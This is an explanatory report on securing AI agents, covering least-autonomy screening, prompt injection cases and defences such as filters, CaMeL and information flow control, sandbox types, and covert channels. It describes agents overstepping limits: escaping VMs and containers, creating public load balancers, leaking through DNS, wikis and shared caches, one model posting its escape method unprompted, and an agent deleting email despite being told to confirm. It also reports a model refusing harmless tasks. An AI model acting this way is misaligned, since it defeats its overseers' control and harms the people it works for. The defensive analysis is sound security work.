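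A company can measure the trade-off on its own jobs. It can replay the requests from completed invoicing jobs against a proposed policy and count how many legitimate ones the policy would have refused. It can then add requests that the policy should refuse and count how many get through. To measure approval fatigue, it can occasionally send an engineer a harmless test request that breaks the rules and record whether they approve it. If most engineers approve these requests, the company should ask for fewer approvals, replacing some with fixed rules.

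### Least autonomy

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the company also runs an access agent, which grants temporary access to the payment code after reading a written justification. The invoicing agent is allowed to write justifications but has no access to the payment code. Each agent has only the permissions it needs, yet the invoicing agent can influence a decision about its own access.

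Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run. Least privilege limits what each agent can access directly. Least autonomy also counts what an agent might achieve through the other agents it can influence. The method has three steps:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree that follows its organisation, and calculate the distance between each pair. If the lowest branch containing both resources is D levels below the top, the distance is 2^-(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity.
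2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, and if the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a chosen threshold. Agents that can communicate directly count as able to influence each other, and all their permissions enter the calculation.
3. Follow the arrows from each agent. Its "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent the arrows lead to.

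A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every arrow, and no arrows create a forbidden combination. Forbidden combinations include an agent that can influence whoever approves its access, and an approver that can influence the agent whose access it approves. The company can also require two areas, such as production systems and financial controls, to stay separate.

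Parisel works through an example with a threshold of 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering, whose lowest shared branch is one level below the top (1.75 × 1/8). One agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something the first has requested. The second agent also reads a deployment policy in Engineering, so the distance between the report and that policy reaches the threshold. The method flags the pair, although both agents are well within their individual limit of 0.5.

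The theorems concern the method's consistency. Parisel proves that the distance between any two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to a third. This holds because each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, while sensitivity changes it by at most a factor of two, so sensitivity cannot make a short organisational distance look like a long one. Parisel also proves that lowering the threshold, or considering a larger group of agents, never removes a warning about a forbidden combination.

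Neither theorem shows that a system without warnings is safe, or that a flagged pair could cause harm. Parisel presents the method as a screening tool and reports no experiments with it. The model leaves out time and the order of actions, and treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart. Its results depend on an accurate description of the company's resources, permissions and approval rules.

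Because of the threshold, the method can miss the kind of fraud that two-person payment rules exist to prevent. Suppose one agent enters payments and can influence another that approves them, and everything they can reach is in Finance. In Parisel's example, the lowest branch they share is at least two levels down, so the distance is at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. That is below the threshold, so the method draws no arrow between them and gives no warning.

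A threshold of zero would catch this pair, since any two agents that can influence each other would then have an arrow between them, but it would also produce more warnings to review. A company with 12 agents has at most 132 ordered pairs to examine, which is probably manageable, but a company with 1,000 agents could have 999,000.

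## Preventing outside text from taking over an agent

Even if the company carefully limits the invoicing agent's permissions, a stranger may be able to influence how the agent uses them through **prompt injection**. This means planting an instruction in text that the agent has to read, such as library documentation or a bug report. For example, a stranger could write in a tax library's documentation that users should upload their configuration files to an outside address for a "compatibility check", and the model may then request the upload.

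Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case involving Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers sorted bug reports with an agent that ran whenever anyone filed one. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed another agent, OpenClaw, with full system access on thousands of computers.

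### The confused deputy

The security firm Grith compared the Cline case to a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

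The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and it could not specify which it was using. Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler permission to write to the file along with the file's name, so that it could write the debugging output only where the user could.

This remedy only partly helps the invoicing agent. The company can make each request carry the engineer's authority instead of the agent's, but the engineer is allowed to read the configuration files. The model's request to upload them doesn't show whether the engineer or the documentation prompted it. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's NCSC.

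The post recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than a party while processing that party's text. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do, which is safe but would prevent the agent from fixing the bug.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

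Many security engineers first met this kind of problem as SQL injection. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor who types part of a command can then change what the database does. Prepared statements solve this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure first, then treats the text only as a value to search for.

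A language model has no equivalent step, because it receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, whoever wrote the earlier ones. Developers can put markers around outside text, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises organisations not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The post also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

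The NCSC's later advice is consistent with this. In May 2026 it published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* jointly with agencies from Australia, the US, Canada and New Zealand. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that this guidance lists prompt injection among the risks that agents share with other systems built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes advice never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to plan for agents that misunderstand their task as well as agents that someone manipulates.

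Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still be vulnerable, because agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find. For example, the tax library's documentation may correctly say to run a setup command first. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. A browser can restrict each script based on the address it came from, but an agent has no reliable record of which text led to which action. Separation also would not protect against false data, such as a wrong account number on an invoice, which could lead the agent to pay the wrong account.

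### Eleven attacks in hindsight

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes 11 attacks on real products. All of them violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive information must not reach places the policy forbids. The table lists the other security principles each attack violated. "Tamper resistance" means that an attacker cannot alter the trusted components, and "human weak link" means that the design did not account enough for human error.

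| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message led it to hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (ports) | A website led it to publish its file system online | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Outside text planted a lasting instruction to leak conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings to allow more commands | Tamper resistance |
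| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the theft of a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output contained codes that took control of the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led it to copy personal data from another site | Human weak link |
| Devin (secrets) | Planted text led it to send out stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket led it to leak credentials | Least privilege |
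| Claude Code | A code file led it to leak keys through a network command | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run a malicious command | Least privilege, human weak link |

Christodorescu and colleagues call these attacks representative but do not explain how they chose them. In an earlier version of the paper, they said they wanted to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities. Ten of the 11 attacks come from the blog of one co-author, Johann Rehberger, who specialises in prompt injection, and all 11 start with planted text. The classification is also uncertain because the paper's descriptions differ from its table on three attacks. As a result, least privilege accounts for six cases in the table and seven in the text.

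Once an attack has succeeded, naming a principle it violated is easy. Secure information flow fits all 11 cases, but a principle that broad does little to help a designer decide what to build first. Claude Code's designers, for example, would not have learned from least privilege which harmless-looking command could send data out. A fair test would apply a principle to a product in advance, then count the attacks it stops and the legitimate work it blocks.

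The researchers acknowledge that some of the remedies do not exist yet. For example, they suggest information flow control for the Operator attack but say that applying it to AI models is an open problem. The analysis is good evidence that familiar kinds of mistake recur in agents, but weak evidence about how many attacks the principles would have prevented.

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

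Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that tested how well current models resist such instructions. Attackers could see the agents' full conversations, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. A model's family and training method affected its resistance more than its general ability did.

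A 0.5 percent success rate would still be a problem for the invoicing company. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). David C's advice to log failed tool calls would help, because an attacker who needs many attempts will probably leave traces of the early ones.

A filter is a separate program that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. Filters do well against fixed attacks, but an attacker can change the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that was not told which defence it faced. A language model wrote an injection, received only a count of how often that injection had succeeded, and used the count to write another, up to six times for each target.

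With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0 percent of the adapted ones succeeded. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6 percent for fixed attacks to 33.4 percent for adapted ones. One successful injection looked like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. None of its sentences read like an order to an AI system, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

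Filters also remove text that the agent needs. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, reduced task completion by a quarter to a half on every model. The researchers found a similar pattern with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard cut task completion from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and 8.2 percent of adapted attacks still succeeded. A more powerful attacker would do better. Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence, large computing resources and access to the model's weights achieved success rates above 90 percent against many published defences.

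The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the user had specified the whole action, and in 54.2 percent when the user had told the agent to do whatever some outside text said. The second figure comes from only four user tasks, but the difference is plausible because an agent instructed to follow a to-do list cannot tell which items the attacker added. The engineer should therefore ask for a particular repair rather than tell the agent to "deal with the ticket".

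### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

Another approach accepts that outside text may fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. Suppose the engineer asks the invoicing agent to find out which version of the tax library fixes a rounding error and to propose an update to it:

1. A privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the release notes, extracts a version number and proposes the update.
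2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the release notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a version number.
4. The interpreter checks where the version number came from and whether the company's policy allows its use, and then proposes the update.

If the release notes contain an order to upload the configuration files, the order may influence the quarantined model's output, but the program has no upload step. The attacker can still make the model return the wrong version number, perhaps for a version with a known flaw. The policy check has to catch that, for example by allowing only versions the company has approved. If the program chooses between two actions, outside text can also influence which one it takes.

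CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which ended up in the summary. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the messaging agent received the summary as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this **boundary laundering**, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes to another agent.

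Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, much as a prepared statement does for a database. They tested it on tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with 949 attack cases for each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
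|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The task-completion figures are for runs without an attack. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test environment with attacks. It completed 91.1 percent of the 45 tasks it did not refuse when run without CaMeL, and 84.4 percent with either version of CaMeL.

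The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, so on these figures CaMeL seems to have large drawbacks and little benefit for them. But the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to fool GPT-5.5. CaMeL is most useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a benchmark can hardly measure that benefit. Its guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which can treat a value as trusted even though outside text influenced it.

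Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in the program. This is a serious drawback for the invoicing job, because an engineer or agent usually has to read a test's error before deciding how to fix it. Ma and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks that include work on GitHub, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. They add that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools. The company could use CaMeL for predictable work such as library updates and rely on isolation for debugging.

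Some less restrictive designs let agents complete more tasks. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, came from outside text rather than from the user. In the AutoDojo tests, it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on the simpler benchmark, and no more than 11 percent of attacks succeeded in any category of task. It also avoided the large drops in task completion that other strong defences caused on AgentDyn. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

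### Tracking where information goes

Permissions determine whether the agent may read a configuration file, while **information flow control** determines where the contents, and anything derived from them, may go afterwards. Each piece of data has labels, and software outside the model checks them before the agent acts.

For the invoicing agent, two labels are enough to show the method. "Secret" marks data that must not leave the company, and "outside" marks data that a stranger could have influenced. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt affected a model's output, so the output has to receive every label that any of its inputs had:

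| Data | Secret | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's message | no | no |
| Configuration file | yes | no |
| Library documentation | no | yes |
| Output after reading the message and documentation | no | yes |
| Output after reading all three | yes | yes |

Suppose the company has two rules: nothing secret may go to the internet, and nothing with an outside label may change the payment settings. If the model has read all three texts, the first rule blocks the upload requested in the documentation, even if no one has recognised the planted instruction.

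The first rule would also block a bug report to the library's developers that contained nothing from the configuration file. As an agent reads more, its output gathers more labels until the agent can do almost nothing, a problem known as label explosion. The company can reduce this problem by having a separate model call write the bug report from the message and documentation alone. That report has no secret label, so the first rule allows it.

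The company can also make exceptions. **Declassification** allows the release of specified secret information, such as the line of the configuration file that gives the library's version number. **Endorsement** allows the agent to use specified outside data as if it were trusted, for a defined purpose. Someone has to authorise these exceptions, and a careless one allows the data flows that the labels were meant to block. A digital signature on the documentation can help with this decision, but it only proves who wrote the text, not that the text is safe.

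Researchers are looking for more precise labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much of each input is present in an output, removing an input to see whether the model's actions change, or tracing the information inside the model. All three remain research problems.

### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a cruder version of the same idea without tracking any labels. In 2025 Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Meta's **Agents Rule of Two** extends this to harmful actions as well as theft. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives its three properties as:

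- exposure to untrusted input
- access to sensitive data or privileged actions
- the ability to communicate externally or change something

An agent should have at most two of these three in one session unless a person approves its actions. The invoicing agent has all three, since it reads outside documentation, has access to the company's source code and proposes changes to it. The company could split the job into one session that reads the documentation without access to the code and another that edits the code without seeing any outside text. But if the first session passes ordinary written notes to the second, those notes could carry a planted instruction, as in boundary laundering. The first session should therefore return only something narrow, such as a version number or a choice from a fixed list.

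The rule is easy to explain and to check during a design review, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works. It is also too coarse to use alone, because an agent with only untrusted input and the ability to change things cannot leak secrets but can still delete a public web page.

### When there is no hostile text

Most of these defences are designed to stop threats from outside, but an agent can also cause harm without hostile input. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Krebs on Security reported the incident and did not mention any planted instruction.

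CaMeL does not prevent such errors either. In some of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones. The agent that had asked for the data carried on because its program did not check whether the data matched the request. CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to write a plan that serves the user. If that model pursues a goal of its own and writes a harmful plan, the interpreter will carry it out unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

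Information flow control still helps in some of these cases. The rule about secrets blocks an upload of the configuration file even if the upload was the agent's own idea. That protection ends if the agent can break into the software that attaches and checks the labels.

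## Isolating an agent that can find new software flaws

A sandbox should keep the agent away from the software that enforces its permissions and labels, and from the rest of the computer. There are many kinds, and the security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, calls the market "exhaustive and exhausting". Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer that runs them. A flaw in any shared part could let the agent out, but a sandbox that shares very little may keep the agent from doing its job.

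### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and devices. Programs send it requests called system calls. A **container** shares the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough to let a program escape. Some operating systems have built-in sandboxes that restrict one program on an engineer's own computer, and these have the same weakness. Containers and built-in sandboxes both let programs run at almost full speed.

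A **user-space kernel**, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the host's kernel and handles the container's system calls. This leaves the agent far fewer ways to attack the host. Programs that make many system calls, such as a test suite that opens thousands of small files, run more slowly, and some software does not run at all. According to CoSAI, gVisor does not support containers inside containers, so it would not suit an agent that has to test a product made of several containers.

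A **virtual machine** (VM) has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the host's processor and memory among the VMs and simulates disks, network cards and screens for each one. An agent that takes over a VM's kernel still controls only that VM. To get out, it has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, a simulated device or the processor. VMs start more slowly than containers and use more memory. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, adds that people usually want to see a VM's screen, move files in and out and give it some network access, all of which require software that the VM shares with its host.

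A **micro virtual machine** (microVM) keeps the separate kernel but drops most of the simulated hardware, so it starts faster than a full VM and gives the agent less to attack. Speed matters because Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, so that nothing carries over from one user to the next. Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready.

An agent may try to work around the limits of a microVM. The programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude, running in a microVM, to test a product that creates small VMs. Claude's microVM could not run another VM inside it, so Claude ran the tests on GitHub's servers, which Willison called a creative solution. The invoicing company should expect similar behaviour if its sandbox lacks something the agent needs, and should decide in advance which other computers the agent may use.

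A **physically separate computer** shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything valuable. The agent can reach other machines only through a network or through files and devices that people move between them. Programs run at full speed, but the company has to buy and maintain the computer, and wiping it between jobs takes much longer than deleting a VM.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in usefulness |
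|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel and processor | Very small | Small |
| User-space kernel | Processor and limited access to the host's kernel | Noticeable with many system calls | Some programs do not run |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, simulated devices and processor | Slower start, more memory | Small |
| Micro virtual machine | Smaller hypervisor, few devices, processor | Short start | Often no display, and no VMs inside it |
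| Separate computer | Nothing, apart from any network or storage that connects them | None while running, slow to reset | Files and updates may need manual transfer |

Podala Narasimha doesn't report measurements of how much running time each type of sandbox adds, and the amount depends heavily on the job. The company can get a better answer by timing the invoicing tests in each type.

The harness can run outside the sandbox. In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released software that does this and runs only the agent's commands inside. Those commands then cannot easily tamper with the harness or read its credentials. But the harness must treat all output from the sandbox as hostile, because a flaw in how it handles that output would give the agent another way out of the sandbox.

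### When an escape stops being expensive

Companies knew that hypervisors could have flaws but trusted them because they expected attackers to save a working escape, like any other zero-day, for valuable targets. An escape could become worthless once a defender noticed it and the supplier fixed the flaw.

This reasoning does not apply to an agent already in the sandbox. The agent did not pick the invoicing company over richer targets, and it has no reason to save an escape for later.

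In August 2026, Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, reported that a cyber-capable OpenAI model had escaped from a standard VM three times. The model had been instructed to escape, so the test measured its ability to do so, not how likely it was to try. Its harness also ran outside the VM, which may have made escape easier. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) agrees that an ordinary VM will not contain such an agent, and quotes Dinaburg's explanation that it exposes too much software to attack, with even a display adding to the problem.

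CoSAI describes an earlier escape that also began with an instruction. A simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview to get out of its container and send a message. The researcher learned from an email that it had succeeded. The system was supposed to reach only a handful of services, but the model had gained broad internet access. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic noted that the model's weights were on a separate system and that the model had reached neither the weights nor any internal service. Keeping valuable assets off the host limited the harm the escape could do.

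Escapes are even easier when the sandbox has known flaws. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package mirror in July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. CoSAI recommends that no part of the isolation have a flaw known to be exploitable, and that organisations measure how quickly they install patches. A company can check that it meets this standard, unlike one that required a sandbox with no flaws at all.

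The old assumption still partly holds for weaker models and for models whose training discourages escapes. In one test CoSAI describes, nine leading models attacked a hardened sandbox. The newer ones tried the standard attacks more thoroughly but missed a gap that other models had found. CoSAI suggests that safety training may explain this, but warns that further training can remove the restraint and that many open-weight models never had it. The invoicing company may therefore never see an escape, but it should still keep the payroll database on a different host.

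### Why "no internet access" was not enough

A **security invariant** is a property that must always hold, such as "this workload cannot reach the internet", where a workload is a job running on an organisation's computers. OpenAI enforced a weaker property. Most of its research workloads had no direct connection to the internet, but the package mirror gave its agents an indirect one.

According to OpenAI, two agents separately took full control of the VMs around their sandboxes on 9 July. When one of them tried to connect to the internet, the network controls blocked it as designed. But the design also allowed traffic from the mirror to leave, and the agent then got out by exploiting the mirror.

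Security engineers use the term **egress** for outgoing traffic and the routes it can take. To find every route, the company should list each service the agent can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on, assuming the agent can take over any of them. This is tedious for a large network, but it would have revealed the mirror as a route to the internet before any agent found it.

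Agents have used other permitted services in similar ways. Some of OpenAI's workloads could view web pages through a central service called WebCache, and on 26 May agents used it to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's platform. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) mention OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and almost every program that uses a network depends on it.

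Podala Narasimha's recommended network policy denies all traffic by default and allows an agent only DNS, a gateway that checks its requests for tools, and a short list of outside addresses, usually just the model's. A sandbox for code the agent has written usually gets no outside access. This is a good starting point, but two of the permitted routes, DNS and the connection to the model, have already served as exits elsewhere. In the test of nine models, some agents reached other websites through features of the service that ran their model, although their sandbox allowed connections only to that service. The company can use a DNS server that answers only for approved names, and turn off the model service's web features when the job does not need them.

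An agent with "read-only" internet access, which lets it read websites but not post to them, can still send out information such as a password. To read a page, the agent has to send the page's address, and the address can contain a message. OpenAI found that agents in training had left notes for each other in much this way.

### Boundaries that the agent cannot move

On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs, and at first denied them any outbound access. It has since been rebuilding the network on the assumption that an agent may take over a whole machine, or even a cluster.

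OpenAI's high-risk workloads now have two separate layers of network restrictions. The sandbox enforces one and the cluster's infrastructure enforces the other, so an agent that escapes its sandbox should still be restricted by the second layer. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any services these workloads can still reach, so that none provides a less protected route around the network restrictions.

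The network boundary also has to be out of the agent's control, as Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor resist tampering implies. On 19 July, agents with administrator access created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. A load balancer receives traffic and distributes it among machines, and these may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added technical controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out. The credentials that can change the firewall have to be kept where no workload can reach them, even one that has become administrator of its own cluster.

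These changes address the routes that agents used in July, but OpenAI has not removed every permitted service. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for some jobs, and other research workloads can get live web pages case by case. Both network layers must allow this traffic, so a flaw in the service could let an agent past both. The DNS case also became known after OpenAI had published its plans, which suggests that its engineers were still finding routes they had not considered.

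### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

Some practitioners blame the July incident mainly on poor sandboxing. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks with a suitable harness. Ptacek thinks the escape surprises only people who assumed that OpenAI had better sandboxes. Ptacek did not test the claim about older models. The shared credential and the unrepaired Linux flaw support it, but OpenAI's agents also found several unknown flaws in the mirror, and finding those would probably have been much harder for an older model. Dinaburg's test is stronger evidence against relying on better construction alone, because it used a standard VM, the sandbox that a careful engineer would have chosen.

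Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity. *Forget the sandbox*, an Axios newsletter (Sabin, 2026), reports that the security industry is also looking past traditional sandboxes. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants "contained systems whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test". His proposal still depends on containment but adds monitoring and testing.

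Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses other people's arguments about sandboxing. The most useful point is that agents can influence each other without leaving their sandboxes. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that OpenAI's agents, though isolated from each other, left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what the recipients did. If people's personal agents passed instructions to each other this way through email, Slack or shared documents, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a harmful program that spreads itself from one computer to the next.

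The part of this argument about sandboxes is hard to dispute, because recipients read the shared cache as part of their job, so no recipient's sandbox has to fail. The part about worms is less certain. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, but adds that nobody has seen one spread outside tests. At the invoicing company, two agents in flawless microVMs can still influence each other through the bug tracker, so the company should apply the defences against prompt injection to text from its own agents as well as text from strangers.

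### Messages that pass through a perfect sandbox

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described a more general version of this difficulty in 1973 and called it the **confinement problem**. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains his example. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, whose owner needs a copy of the bill but must not learn the data. The program could leak some of the data to the owner by encoding it in the amount it charges.

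Suppose the customer can tell that a bill of about £103 is reasonable, but not whether it should be £103.17 or £103.58. The pence can then take any of 100 values, so each bill can carry log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Twelve monthly bills can carry about 80 bits, enough for ten letters at eight bits each. A route like this, which nobody intended for communication, is called a **covert channel**.

The customer can close this channel by calculating the bill and letting the owner only accept or reject it. Lampson suspected that finding and removing every covert channel would often be impossible, even in a moderately complicated system, and advised limiting how much information the remaining ones can carry. For example, if the customer can check the bill closely enough to leave only two plausible amounts, the channel carries at most one bit per bill.

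Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice may not limit the harm when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about which information matters and how the other will interpret a signal. Unlike an ordinary billing program, which might leak a random fragment of a customer's record, a strategic agent can choose to leak the most damaging fact. If the agent and the owner both recognise that the important question is whether the customer will default on a loan, the agent can answer it with a single bit, without using any of the channel's capacity to agree on what the bit means.

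In Schroeder de Witt's analysis, a limit on information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel can carry less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The last condition is easy to meet for some assets and nearly impossible for others. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 1,000 bytes per second, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about 16 years, but copying a 40-character password would take 0.04 seconds. OpenAI's new monitoring includes alarms for unusual volumes of traffic. These could help protect a model's weights, but a stolen credential would be far too small to trigger them.

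Critics could object that agents are only compressing their messages, which the classical theory already allows for. Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, but is concerned that the agents choose what to keep according to the harm it can do. Another objection is that better models also make better monitors. Schroeder de Witt replies that better monitoring mostly reduces the flow of information, while more capable agents get better at using whatever still gets through.

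The argument is conceptual, with no experiments. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in 2026 were mostly readable, so the incident does not show agents communicating in ways that monitors cannot detect. The practical advice to limit both the leak and what agents could achieve with leaked information is still useful now. A password that works from only one machine does little harm if it gets out, and a payment system that refuses large transfers limits the damage even if two agents secretly agree on one.

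### Three layers and a thousand attempts

Even several layers of isolation can leave a significant risk of escape over many attempts. Suppose an agent must get through a microVM, a firewall on the host and a firewall for the whole cluster, and that each fails in 5 percent of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in one attempt is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.000125)^1000, or about 12 percent, which is too high for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents.

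Escape is much more likely if the layers share a flaw. They might all accept the same administrator password, or both firewalls might let through traffic for the same faulty service. If an attempt has a 2 percent chance of exploiting a shared flaw, its chance of escape is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125, or about 0.02, almost all of it from the shared flaw. That is about 160 times the chance without the shared flaw.

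Agents that share discoveries also break the independence assumption, even when the layers have no flaw in common. In the first calculation, when an agent gets through the microVM but fails at the host's firewall, the next agent has to start again. If the failed agent instead leaves a note explaining what worked, each new agent can begin where the most successful earlier one stopped, so the group needs to defeat each layer only once. This takes 58 attempts on average, compared with 8,000 for agents that work alone.

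| Chance of at least one escape | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, agents work alone | 0.0125% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Shared flaw with a 2% chance per attempt | 2% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Independent layers, agents share discoveries | 0.0125% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The percentages for each layer are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The comparison also assumes that a way through a layer keeps working after an agent finds it. OpenAI writes that with several independent controls, a group of agents must get around all of them at the same time. That is true only if the defenders repair a broken layer before the next agent arrives. Otherwise the agents can defeat the controls one at a time, even over several days.

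The company can therefore make its existing layers more effective by preventing later agents from using what earlier ones discovered. It should delete each sandbox after the job, replace any credentials the agent could have seen, and prevent agents from writing to anything that later agents read. An alarm should sound when the first layer fails, even if the others hold. Adding a fourth layer helps much less if agents can still pass on what they find. In this example, it raises the average number of attempts from 58 to 77.

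Layers should also come from different suppliers or use different mechanisms where possible. Two firewalls that run the same software probably have the same unknown flaws. Products with different code can still share a weakness if one administrator's account controls both.

### How much isolation to use

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. This is a good reason to choose a sandbox mainly by what the agent could damage, since a model's good record may not continue after an update.

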